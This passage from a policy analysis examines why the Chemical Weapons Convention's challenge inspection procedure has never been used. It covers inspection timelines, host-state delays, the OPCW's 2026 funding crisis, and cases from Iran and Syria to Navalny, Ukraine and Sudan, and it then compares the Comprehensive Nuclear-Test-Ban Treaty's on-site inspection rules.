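An advance team also creates a legal problem, because the host's time limits run from the team's arrival and, as the OPCW pointed out, the treaty does not explicitly cover a team that arrives in parts. In the scenario, the time limits run from the first landing. A host that counted from the last landing could claim about another day before it had to let anyone in.

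A host that examines every piece of equipment at the airport can take four to six hours. The 36-hour limit leaves enough time for this at most sites, but the OPCW's routine inspections suggest that it would be tight in a large country. In some of the about 1,300 inspections the organization had carried out by the end of 2002, the journey from the point of entry took well over the twelve hours the treaty allows, particularly where a large country had named only one point of entry. Equipment containing radioactive sources or other dangerous goods also often reached the site too late for the inspectors to use, because of national transport rules.

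### Three days at the gate

By 05:00 on 4 July in the scenario, the inspectors are at the gates, the two sides have agreed on the perimeter, and the briefing is over. The host then announces that it will open the site in 72 hours, which is 108 hours after the advance team landed. Nothing is left to negotiate, so this wait, well over half of the access delay, is purely the host's choice.

It is less clear whether the host is entitled to the full 108 hours. Paragraph 39 requires access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours as the outer limit. The US Department of Defense considered the full period an absolute right, although Tucker calls this controversial. A host may need some of the time to find out who owns the site, obtain a usable map and secure its secrets. Under the Department's reading, the host could keep inspectors waiting even after finishing these tasks, and the treaty gives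 inspectors no way to speed it up.

American law could add more delay. If the owner of a private site refuses entry, the US government must obtain a criminal warrant that specifies the place and purpose of the search. If a site has three unwilling owners, the government needs three warrants. According to the workshop's participants, most other countries have laws that let inspectors in without a warrant.

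### The 84 hours inside

Inspectors can do useful work in 84 hours, but much less than one might expect, because few of them can search at once. The participants expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight on reports and support, and eight resting, so a team of 30 would have about ten people inspecting at any moment. The plan also called for three or four groups of two or three people to watch the gates and key buildings around the clock. That would take at least six of the ten, leaving no more than four to search some 50 buildings.

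Sampling is slower still. Unpacking, calibrating and testing the laboratory takes four to six hours. The Secretariat estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse five to seven samples on site: two of soil or surface wipes, two or three of liquids, and one or two of wastewater. To get results before they leave, inspectors should take the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which leaves only the first 36 hours to decide where to sample.

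A host can exploit this. In the scenario, the host refuses a request to sample some drums of apparent chemical waste on the last day, when at most 17 hours remain. It offers wastewater from the treatment plant instead and insists on software that hides part of the result. The analysis finishes in time in the scenario, which seems optimistic given the 48-hour rule.

The host also sends all the workers home during the inspection. It presents this as a favour, since an empty plant is easier to walk around and needs only one open gate. But the inspectors can then interview only the manager, and they lose time while someone looks for keys. In the research laboratory, they may enter five of fifteen rooms. They pick the five at random by number, and all turn out to be empty. Some participants considered this a misuse of random selection, which suits rows of identical bunkers. Several of them would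 have let the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms.

Gaps in the OPCW's staff made things worse. It employed few interpreters who understood technical vocabulary, and under the treaty it could add outside linguists to a team only after a lengthy approval process. The participants agreed that a team should not rely only on the host's interpreters. The OPCW also did not recruit specialists in forensic computing (recovering and examining data from computers). Inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own skills allowed, and the host could restrict access to computer records anyway.

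The fictional inspection ends with unresolved ambiguities and no proof. The participants thought this was realistic, because a violator would rather take the blame for refusing access than let inspectors into a building full of chemical shells.

The 20-day deadline for the draft final report looks doubtful even with a cooperative host. The 20 days are meant to leave time for outside laboratories to analyse samples. In early 2003 the Secretariat rehearsed the full cycle with two laboratories, accompanying the samples itself, and the cycle took longer than 20 days. In an earlier exercise, a sample sat at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months.

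### Readiness since 2025

The OPCW Director-General's note *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (7 July 2025) says the organization is ready. The OPCW now has a new Office of Special Missions and an operations room that supports deployed teams around the clock, and it keeps enough equipment in stock to send a team within the treaty's time limits. Its inspectors have gained field experience from missions to Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere, but those missions were not challenge inspections, so they did not test the deadlines for perimeters and access.

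Recent training has been small in scale. In May 2025, thirteen inspectors practised challenge inspection scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia, and sixteen people attended a workshop on the practical side of such inspections. Inspectors normally have to leave after seven years, which makes it hard to keep experience in the organization, but since November 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors.

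The note expresses more concern about the members, many of which have not made the standing arrangements that the treaty requires so that a team can enter quickly. The table compares the note's figures with those in the 2003 paper.

| Arrangement | Members that had made it, 2002–2003 | Members that had made it, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas for inspectors, or no visa needed | 100 of 151 (66%) | 144 of 193 (75%) |
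| Named point of entry | 98 of 147 (67%) | 142 of 193 (74%) |
| Clearance number for unscheduled aircraft | 79 of 147 (54%) | 94 of 193 (49%) |

The last figure of 94 includes 28 members that had only explained how to speed up a clearance if the need arose. In addition, 107 members had provided no information on usable radio frequencies. Some of these states are probably just disorganized, but a government with something to hide could slow a team down by leaving the paperwork undone, and it would look no different from dozens of others. The twelve-hour notice and the 36-hour journey to the site therefore depend on the host cooperating long before anyone makes an accusation.

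### The 2026 funding crisis

In the autumn of 2026 the Secretariat's part of the timetable became uncertain too. On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). It had already used up a reserve of €8 million. The weapons expert Gregory Koblentz told Reuters that, as of October, the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for the year. If it had paid nothing more by 23 November, its unpaid contribution made up about two thirds of the shortfall.

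Dallafior asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The pause covers training and other help for members, as well as deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. Koblentz expected the shortage to also prevent new operations, such as investigations of chemical weapons use in Ukraine and Sudan.

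A challenge inspection would be a new and expensive operation. At the time of the 2002 workshop, the OPCW's budget had no separate line for one, so the money would have had to come out of routine inspections. The participants suggested a contingency fund, but concluded that members would have to find the money when it was needed.

The pause does not suspend the right to request an inspection, and a request would still start the twelve-hour period in which the Council can object. But a state may now have more reason to ask beforehand whether the Secretariat can act at once, as paragraph 3 of Part X allows. If the Director-General concludes that the Secretariat can no longer respond in time, she can ask the Council under the same paragraph to improve the situation "in the future", which would not help a state with an urgent suspicion.

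## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In its readiness note of 7 July 2025, the latest official count, the OPCW told the Executive Council that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. No member had requested an investigation of alleged use either, the treaty's other formal procedure, in which inspectors examine the site of a reported chemical attack. There is no sign of a first request since then. The governments that discussed Ukraine and Sudan in The Hague that November called for other measures. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, which followed a European announcement in February 2026, still describes the mechanism as unused.

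Members have had plenty of suspicions in the meantime. Five of them show what governments did when they could have filed a request.

### Iran and Syria

Iran was the first serious candidate for a challenge inspection. It had told the OPCW that it had closed its chemical weapons programme, but American officials were saying publicly around 2000 that the programme continued. The allegation was close to the case negotiators had in mind in the 1980s, of hidden stocks and factories in a member state at peace. The United States repeated the accusation for years without requesting an inspection. Unlike a public accusation, a request would eventually have required it to name a site.

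Members that suspected Syria had little reason to request a challenge inspection under Article IX, because they had created a special arrangement with no perimeter negotiations and no 108-hour allowance. Syria joined the treaty on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after poison gas killed large numbers of civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. On 27 September the Executive Council adopted a decision that gave inspectors an immediate and unfettered right to inspect any site in Syria. If a member named a site as part of the chemical weapons programme, the Secretariat had to inspect it unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Director-General still reports every month under this decision, as in the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

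In practice the special access could be slow. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 article by Greengarden, a law student, follows the case of Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus. In November 2016 the Council ordered inspections there twice a year. The Secretariat told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The inspectors got in on 25 February, 37 days after the first notice. A challenge inspection with the shortest notice would have given Syria about five days. The inspectors also didn't see every area of the sites they visited in that first round.

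According to Greengarden, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma on 7 April 2018, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including Barzah. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, asked why governments that knew enough to choose these targets had not sent inspectors to them. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching the strikes.

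His argument is weaker for Barzah than it looks. Inspectors had visited five months before the strike and found no scheduled chemicals and no activity that violated the treaty. Greengarden suspects that the centre held chlorine, but chlorine is legal in a pharmaceutical laboratory, so inspectors would have struggled to prove a violation from a few cylinders on another visit. The allies also wanted to punish the attack and deter another, and an inspection would have done neither quickly.

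### Navalny and the clarification procedure

In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell into a coma on a journey in Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok, a nerve agent of a type the Soviet Union had developed, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. That October Russia asked the OPCW to send experts but did not accept the terms the organization proposed, and the talks stalled, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*.

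A year later, on 5 October 2021, Britain and 44 other members put written questions to Russia under paragraph 2 of Article IX, which gives the recipient ten days to answer. Meier and Kelle (2021), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, call this the treaty's softest instrument for addressing suspected violations. The 45 members asked what Russia had done about the poisoning, what it had found, what it would do next, and where its cooperation with the OPCW stood. They presented the matter as a possible failure to enforce the ban under domestic law and did not accuse Russia of using a chemical weapon, so Russia could cooperate without admitting guilt.

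Russia replied within two days with 235 pages of correspondence, press articles and parliamentary questions, along with its own questions for Western governments to answer by 16 October. By 2 November it had assessed the answers from Britain, Germany, France and Sweden (Russian Federation, 2021). In a separate note to London, Russia recalled that a reply under paragraph 2 must be sufficient to resolve the doubt (Russian Federation, 2021). Its own reply was criticised for failing to meet that standard, and in 2022 the European Union was still asking Russia to answer the 45 states' questions (European Union, 2022).

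The treaty has further steps for a state that gets no satisfactory answer:

1. Under paragraph 4, it can put its questions through the Executive Council.
2. If the reply falls short, it can have the Council ask for more, and the Council can call on the Director-General to assemble a group of experts, who examine the available information.
3. It can then request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it considers appropriate.
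4. Under paragraph 7, if the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, it can ask for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties.

None of these steps puts an inspector on the accused state's territory, and the 45 states did not request a challenge inspection after asking their questions.

The second Navalny case went one step further. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from Navalny's body contained epibatidine, a poison found in the skin of an Ecuadorian frog. He had died in a Russian prison colony two years earlier. The five states submitted a request under paragraph 4 on 5 March, and Russia answered on 13 March, within the ten-day limit, according to the covering note to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France sent the Council a further letter on 4 May, according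 to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). That was 60 days after the request, which may be a coincidence.

In Russia's public defence, its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that toxins fall under the biological weapons treaty and so are outside the OPCW's remit (Lenta.ru, *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026)). This is a poor reading of the chemical weapons treaty, which covers every toxic chemical intended as a weapon and lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, in Schedule 1. He also suggested that someone in the West could have added epibatidine to the samples, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. An inspection in Russia could hardly settle the tampering claim, because it concerns what happened to the samples after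 they left the country.

### Ukraine and Sudan

In Ukraine, the alleged weapon is mostly tear gas. Police may use it, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In May 2024, the OPCW considered the allegations "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. On 20 September, Ukrainian troops recovered a grenade and soil from a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region. An OPCW team visited at Ukraine's request, and two laboratories found the tear gas CS in the grenade and the soil beside it.

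Because the OPCW's report did not blame anyone, Ukraine ran its own investigation with OPCW help and published a report in November 2026 blaming Russian forces. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the grenade. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, with troops needing medical care in 3,000 of them. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union asked that the perpetrators be identified through the OPCW as the next step (*Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, The Straits Times).

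Russia, which denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them, has not requested a challenge inspection either, though it has had the same right to do so as Ukraine's allies. In July 2026 it submitted information to the Council alleging that Ukraine had fired munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). By November Moscow was hoping that OPCW experts would visit in 2027, according to Fenin (2026, *Следствие везли*).

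Governments have done the least over Sudan. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Sudan's government to release the findings of its investigation into reports that it had used chemical weapons. In October the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* asked Sudan to complete that investigation. The UK was still waiting in November, eight months after its first statement, when the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeated the request and added a reference to reports of "more systematic use".

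### The missions that took its place

The OPCW has sent special missions, which it describes as ad hoc and interim, to countries including Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

In a technical assistance visit, such as the 2024 mission to Ukraine, experts go to a member that asks for help, collect or receive samples and have laboratories identify the chemical. Because the host wants the visit, it is quick to arrange but seldom reaches the territory of the state under suspicion. Russia was an exception when it requested a visit in 2020, but no visit took place.

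Fact-finding missions establish whether someone used a chemical weapon. According to RUSI's 2024 commentary *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General of the OPCW, set one up for Syria on his general authority. Such a mission can handle many allegations over several years without a new request for each. His successor, Fernando Arias, took a narrower view of the office's powers. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), he told members that the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation and that only they can take decisive action.

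The Investigation and Identification Team also names those responsible. Members created it for Syria through a decision at a special session of the Conference in 2018. Paragraph 20 of that decision lets any state investigating chemical weapons use on its own territory ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the perpetrators. RUSI recommended this route for Ukraine because it needs no vote and no earlier finding by a fact-finding mission, and the 2026 investigation proceeded in much the same way.

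Most of these missions investigate a known attack to determine what the chemical was and sometimes who used it. A challenge inspection can also look for weapons that have not been used, which was the issue in Iran. In Syria, a fourth body, the Declaration Assessment Team, served that purpose by checking the government's list of what it owned.

### Six explanations, five cases

Governments rarely explain why they did not do something, so most of the proposed reasons for not requesting an inspection come from outside experts, and some are guesses. The table gives a judgement of how well each reason fits each case.

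| Reason not to request | Iran, around 2000 | Syria under Assad | Russia over Navalny | Battlefield in Ukraine | Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would expose intelligence sources | plausible | weak for the sites bombed in 2018 | plausible | weak | plausible |
| Finding nothing would help the accused | plausible | strong | strong | weak | plausible |
| The accused would retaliate in kind | possible | weak | strong | partial | weak |
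| Evidence would be gone before entry | partial | partial | strong | partial | unclear |
| A powerful state protects the accused | weak | partial | partial | partial | weak |
| Cheaper substitutes were available | weak | strong | partial | strong | weak |

**A request can expose intelligence sources.** In RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step* (2021), weapons expert Gregory Koblentz said Britain would need superb intelligence to know where in Russia to take samples, and sending inspectors there might reveal how it knew. Even if the accuser keeps its evidence secret, its choice of building is a clue to its sources. This concern fits the Navalny case and probably Iran. It doesn't explain the lack of a request in 2018, when the allies bombed three sites in Syria and so revealed that they knew about them. There is less to protect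 in Ukraine, where the known attack sites are trenches and the evidence includes a public video.

A challenge inspection may find no violation, and the accused state will present that as proof that there was none. Two inspections of Barzah before the strikes found nothing, and this became an argument against the governments that bombed it, even though inspectors had not seen every area in the first round and the host had had weeks to prepare. The risk of finding nothing is high when the suspected activity is small, as with Novichok. It is lower in Ukraine, because two laboratories had already confirmed the gas, but it would rise again if inspectors had to look inside Russia for the stocks used in the attacks.

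Meier and Kelle warned in 2021 that Russia could answer a challenge inspection with one of its own. This is easy to believe, because that October Russia took only two days to use the treaty's mildest procedure against the states that had just used it against Russia. The likely targets would be Western defence laboratories, which handle nerve agents legally and have secrets to protect. Still, the British trials had found that a well-prepared host can give some access to any building, so a counter-inspection should be more of a nuisance than a disaster. Fear of retaliation also did not stop the five European states from returning with a stronger request in 2026. It explains very little in Sudan's case, since a government facing these accusations has more to lose from an exchange of inspections than Britain has.

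One possible reason is that the evidence could be gone before inspectors arrived. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW expert, told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory could have made the epibatidine and that its staff could easily remove the traces before an inspection. Koblentz made a similar point about Novichok. By October 2021 Russia had had more than a year since the poisoning to clean up, so a few days' difference in when inspectors got access would hardly have mattered. This only partly explains why no state requested an inspection in Iran, which could have trucked away shells but not a factory.

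Russia backed Assad, and it can veto any UN Security Council resolution about Syria or about itself. A government may see little point in requesting an inspection if it expects no response to the findings. Russia could not have stopped the inspection itself, since that takes 31 votes on the Executive Council, where it has not had a seat since May 2024. It lost the 2023 election with 65 votes when it needed 66, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*. It also cannot always prevent a response, as members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over Russian objections.

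The availability of substitutes accounts well for the lack of challenge inspection requests over Syria and Ukraine, where members got laboratory results and some attribution of blame without invoking Article IX. In the Navalny case, the substitutes only partly replaced an inspection, because the OPCW could confirm the poison in samples taken in Germany but never got a mission into Russia. Substitutes explain least about Iran, since the special teams were set up more than a decade later, and about Sudan, where the request has been for a national investigation.

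No single reason covers all five cases. In the Navalny case, several applied at once, and any of them might have been enough. Sudan is the hardest case to explain with these reasons. Koblentz refers to Sudanese production of chemical weapons as well as their use, and a production site would be a proper target for a challenge inspection. The war is an obstacle to any inspection team, and the OPCW's funding crisis has since added another. Perhaps no government cares enough about the case to put political effort into it, a motive that experts on the treaty seldom list.

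### Could non-use be a success?

If the threat of inspection deters a government from building a weapons factory, other states have no reason to request an inspection. The recent accusations against Russia are at least compatible with this explanation. The treaty's drafters worried about mass production, which needs large plants and stores that inspectors can find. Experts cited by RFE/RL thought that any Russian Novichok production was probably small and easy to hide, which is the scale a cheating state would choose if it feared inspection. But poisoning one man does not take a large factory, so the small scale may have nothing to do with fear of inspectors.

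Some older evidence also counts against the deterrent. A U.S. official told RFE/RL that Western intelligence agencies had doubted Russia's declarations since at least 2002, when security forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis and about 130 hostages died. The official took the quantity of gas as a sign that Russia had a production and storage system. If that is right, about two decades of suspicion led to no request for an inspection, and Moscow could infer that further suspicion would not lead to one either.

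Defenders of the present practice can also argue that members didn't need challenge inspections because routine inspections and special missions were enough. Meier and Kelle report that by 2021 members had destroyed more than 98 per cent of the world's declared chemical weapons under OPCW verification, including some 40,000 tons in Russia. This achievement concerns declared weapons, though, while challenge inspections are intended for undeclared ones.

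By October 2024, 26 questions about Syria's chemical weapons declaration remained open, and the government had amended it 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. About a year after Assad fell that December, UN officials said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*).

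Syria's new government gave inspectors free access. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the former regime disclosed a location with undeclared items, according to a statement by the Director-General that the OPCW (2026) published. The inspectors still had to wait until 2026 to visit because the area was unsafe.

Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members in November 2026 that the Secretariat had found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria that May, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). SNHR describes intact munitions, precursor chemicals and production equipment at sites the old government had never disclosed. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, and in early November they identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.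 Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

These finds count against both favourable readings. The threat of inspection did not make Assad's government give up these weapons. It kept them for the eleven years it belonged to the treaty, even though inspectors had a broader right of access than a challenge inspection would have given them. The other channels did better, because they showed that the declaration was incomplete, but they did not lead inspectors to the munitions while Assad was in power.

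It is unclear whether a challenge inspection would have found Syria's hidden chemical weapons. The state requesting an inspection has to name a location, and the crucial information in 2025 came from insiders who could speak only after the regime had fallen. Some foreign government may have known of a site earlier and kept quiet, but there is no public evidence of this. Not knowing where to look seems to have been at least as much of an obstacle as reluctance to ask. The weapons also did not disappear over those years, so the fear that evidence will be gone before inspectors enter applies less generally than the Navalny case suggests. Syria is only one case, however, and it joined the treaty during a civil war and under threat of American attack, so it is weak evidence of how the treaty affects calmer and more careful states.

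### A request on Ukrainian territory

The RUSI commentary describes a way to make a first request. The treaty lets a member request a challenge inspection at any location on the territory of any other member, even if that member is not the one under suspicion. Ukraine cannot request an inspection of its own territory, but Poland, for example, could request one there to clarify whether Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

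A challenge inspection in Ukraine would avoid most of the usual difficulties. Ukraine would want the inspectors in, so it would have no reason to dispute the perimeter or delay access for the full 108 hours. The requesting state would have no secret source to protect if it chose a trench where Ukraine had already collected samples. The inspected state may not take part in a vote to stop the inspection, but that state would be Ukraine, so Russia could vote on an inspection of its own conduct if it regained its seat on the Executive Council.

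The proposal's main weakness is access to the front line. According to RUSI, inspectors could work there only with a ceasefire and the support of both sides, and the perpetrators would probably try to destroy evidence first, which all but rules out the inspection. RUSI sees more promise in an investigation of alleged use, which Ukraine could request itself. Under the rules for such an investigation, local people might collect the samples while inspectors supervise from elsewhere. The OPCW did something similar in March 2018, when a team in The Hague watched by satellite link as people took samples at a former weapons store in Ruwagha, Libya. Russia would very likely reject evidence collected this way. A request for assistance under Article X would also trigger an investigation, though the fund for such assistance held less than €1.6 million in 2024.

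A challenge inspection might also add little to the laboratory results of 2024 and the report of 2026. It would mainly oblige the Executive Council to discuss the findings, which members did not have to do with the technical assistance report. But the Council's members already know most of what the inspectors would tell them.

The larger disagreement is about the precedent a first inspection would set. One view is that a failed inspection would do lasting harm. The accuser would lose credibility, and so might the inspectors, as RFE/RL's report warned. Other governments would see how much a host can delay and cover up without penalty. Meier and Kelle feared that the quarrel with Russia could grow until Russia threatened to leave the treaty, which would put at risk the routine inspections that do work.

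Others argue that the right to request a challenge inspection will gradually be lost if no state uses it. Greengarden argues that using it would reinforce the norm against chemical weapons. The RUSI paper recommends that members use the treaty's procedures against Russia even if they expect little from them, because a refusal to cooperate would then be on record. The FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained in February 2026 that members had responded to Russia's conduct with statements, exclusion from leading posts and written questions. It pressed for an OPCW investigation in Russia itself.

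The two sides may have different first cases in mind. The warnings apply well to a search for a few grams of nerve agent in Russia, where failure is likely and the accused can retaliate. They apply much less when the site is large, the intelligence is good and the host cannot retaliate, and a success in such a case would give later requests some credibility. Members have been waiting for a case like this since 1997, and each year of waiting makes the first request more dramatic than the treaty's negotiators intended.

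## On-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

No state has carried out an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty either, but here the reason is that the treaty is not legally in force.

The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. According to the text in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), it takes effect 180 days after 44 named states all ratify it. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study by the London research centre VERTIC, that these are the states that took part in the negotiations and had significant nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Any one of them can hold up the test ban, whereas no single government could hold up the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications from any states.

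Nine states must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in the autumn of 2026. They include India, Israel and Pakistan, as well as the United States, which has never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 and said it wanted parity with the United States. 188 states have signed, most recently Tonga in July 2026. Floyd regards a signature as a commitment not to test, but it gives other states no right to inspect.

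States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the confirmed tests since 1996, and none of the three has signed the treaty.

### The request and its evidence

Article IV of the treaty and Part II of its Protocol set out how an inspection would work. Any member could request one on another member's territory or in an area that belongs to no state, such as the high seas. Inspectors would look for signs of an explosion and, as far as possible, collect facts that help identify who was responsible.

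Paragraph 37 of Article IV requires an inspection request to rest on data from the International Monitoring System, on technical information that a state has gathered lawfully by its own means, such as satellites, or on both. The monitoring system is a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories that detect seismic waves, sound in the air and the oceans, and airborne radioactivity, and more than 90 per cent of it is ready. A defector's account would apparently not be enough, although a state could include one in a request under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some negotiators had wanted to exclude states' own technical information as well, according to Chalmers and Wingo.

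The request must give the estimated place, depth and time of the event with margins of error, a map of the proposed search area, and "all data upon which the request is based" (Protocol, Part II, paragraph 41). The requesting government therefore cannot rely on data it keeps secret, whereas an accuser under the Chemical Weapons Convention can hold back sensitive intelligence. A government with good sensors near a test site has to decide whether to reveal how good they are. Even if it does, other members may not understand the data or trust it.

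The accuser must also report the result of any earlier consultation with the suspected state, or explain why there was none. A state must answer a direct question within 48 hours, compared with ten days under the chemical treaty. A question sent through the Executive Council takes at most 96 hours (24 + 48 + 24), compared with twelve days under the chemical treaty.

India, Israel and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to make consultation compulsory before any inspection request. Others objected that the evidence would fade during consultation. The negotiators agreed that members "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve the matter, but did not define how much effort is enough. A CTBTO working group began drafting guidelines on this in 2002 and shelved them a year later.

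If the Executive Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend that state's rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. For such requests, the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions only charging the state for costs.

### Thirty votes in 96 hours

The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and to all members within 24. The Director-General also asks the accused state for an explanation, due within 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, so it may have only about a day to consider the explanation. Meanwhile, the Technical Secretariat prepares the inspection, and it stops if the Council does not approve it.

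Approving an inspection takes at least 30 votes from the Council's 51 members. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by withholding their votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of that treaty's own Executive Council vote to stop it within twelve hours, so 11 members can ensure that it proceeds by not voting to stop it.

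| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes and their effect | 31 stop the inspection | 30 approve the inspection |
| Result if too few members vote | the inspection goes ahead | no inspection |
| Members who can secure that result by withholding votes | 11 (27%) | 22 (43%) |

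Suppose that about 40 per cent of each Council favours an inspection, 40 per cent opposes it and the rest would rather not take sides. On the chemical treaty's Council, that means 16 in favour, 16 against and nine uncommitted. The inspection goes ahead even if all nine join the opponents, because that makes only 25 votes against. On the test-ban Council, with 20 in favour, 20 against and 11 uncommitted, the state requesting the inspection has to win over ten of the 11.

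Neither the state requesting an inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote on it. If both sit on the Executive Council, 49 members can vote. Approval still requires 30 votes, so 20 members can block the inspection.

A stricter voting rule is easier to defend for nuclear tests than for chemical weapons, because members can examine the monitoring data before they decide. But an inspection is most useful when the data are ambiguous, which is also when 30 votes are hardest to find. The US National Academy of Sciences, which Chalmers and Wingo cite, acknowledged that the Council might demand so much evidence that it never orders an inspection.

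### From the request to the search area

The team must reach the point of entry within six days of the request. If the Council takes its full 96 hours to decide, inspectors have two days left to get there. The host receives formal notice at least 24 hours before they arrive, but it learns the proposed search area within six hours of the request's submission.

The notice period can last almost six days. Inspectors may then have to wait up to 72 hours after landing before they start work, so the total access delay can reach almost nine days. At an undeclared chemical site with the shortest notice, the longest permitted access delay is five days. The extra time does less harm in a nuclear test inspection than in a search for chemical shells, because the host can drive away drilling rigs, pull out cables and level the ground, but cannot remove a cavity several hundred metres down.

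The inspectors also avoid the dispute over the perimeter that can take up much of the time in a challenge inspection, because the Director-General sets the boundary of the search area in the inspection mandate after consulting the state that requested the inspection. The host must bring the team and its equipment to the area within 36 hours of the team's landing, unless the two sides agree on another time. The CTBTO expects briefings, equipment checks and the journey to fill these 36 hours. The team spends the next 36 hours setting up its base.

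The search area must be a single piece of land or sea of no more than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across. At most 40 team members may be in the country at once, except during drilling. For a full-sized area, that means at least 25 square kilometres per person, and more if some members work as drivers, interpreters or cooks instead of searching. By comparison, the fictional chemical complex in the 2002 workshop had 30 inspectors for less than three square kilometres.

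A team this small has to narrow down the area quickly, which is easiest from the air. The treaty entitles it to up to twelve hours of overflight in total, but only with binoculars, cameras and position-finding equipment. Inspectors may carry infrared, gamma-radiation and magnetic instruments only on additional flights, which need the host's agreement. The host can therefore refuse an aerial radiation survey, the fastest kind, without violating the treaty, and the team then has to take its measurements on the ground.

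The host also has the final say over access to any particular place, but if it refuses access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means. According to Chalmers and Wingo, it can declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in all, which is at most five per cent of a full-sized search area. The chemical treaty has no equivalent limit. Inspectors may look into a restricted site from its boundary, but four square kilometres is easily large enough to contain the mouth of a test tunnel and the buildings around it.

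### Up to 130 days

An inspection may last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more. Both periods count from the day of approval, not from the inspectors' arrival.

| Stage | What inspectors may do | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| Up to day 25 after approval | look, photograph, measure radiation, take samples, listen for aftershocks | 30 votes approve the inspection |
| Continuation, up to day 60 | all of the above, plus seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical measurements | continues unless 26 vote to stop it |
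| Extension, up to day 130 | the activities named in the team's request for more time | 26 votes approve it |
| Drilling | bore for radioactive samples | 26 votes approve it |
| Early end, on the team's recommendation | leave | ends unless 34 vote against |

The team must send the Council a progress report within the first 25 days, and the Council then has 72 hours to stop the inspection. It also has 72 hours to make each later decision.

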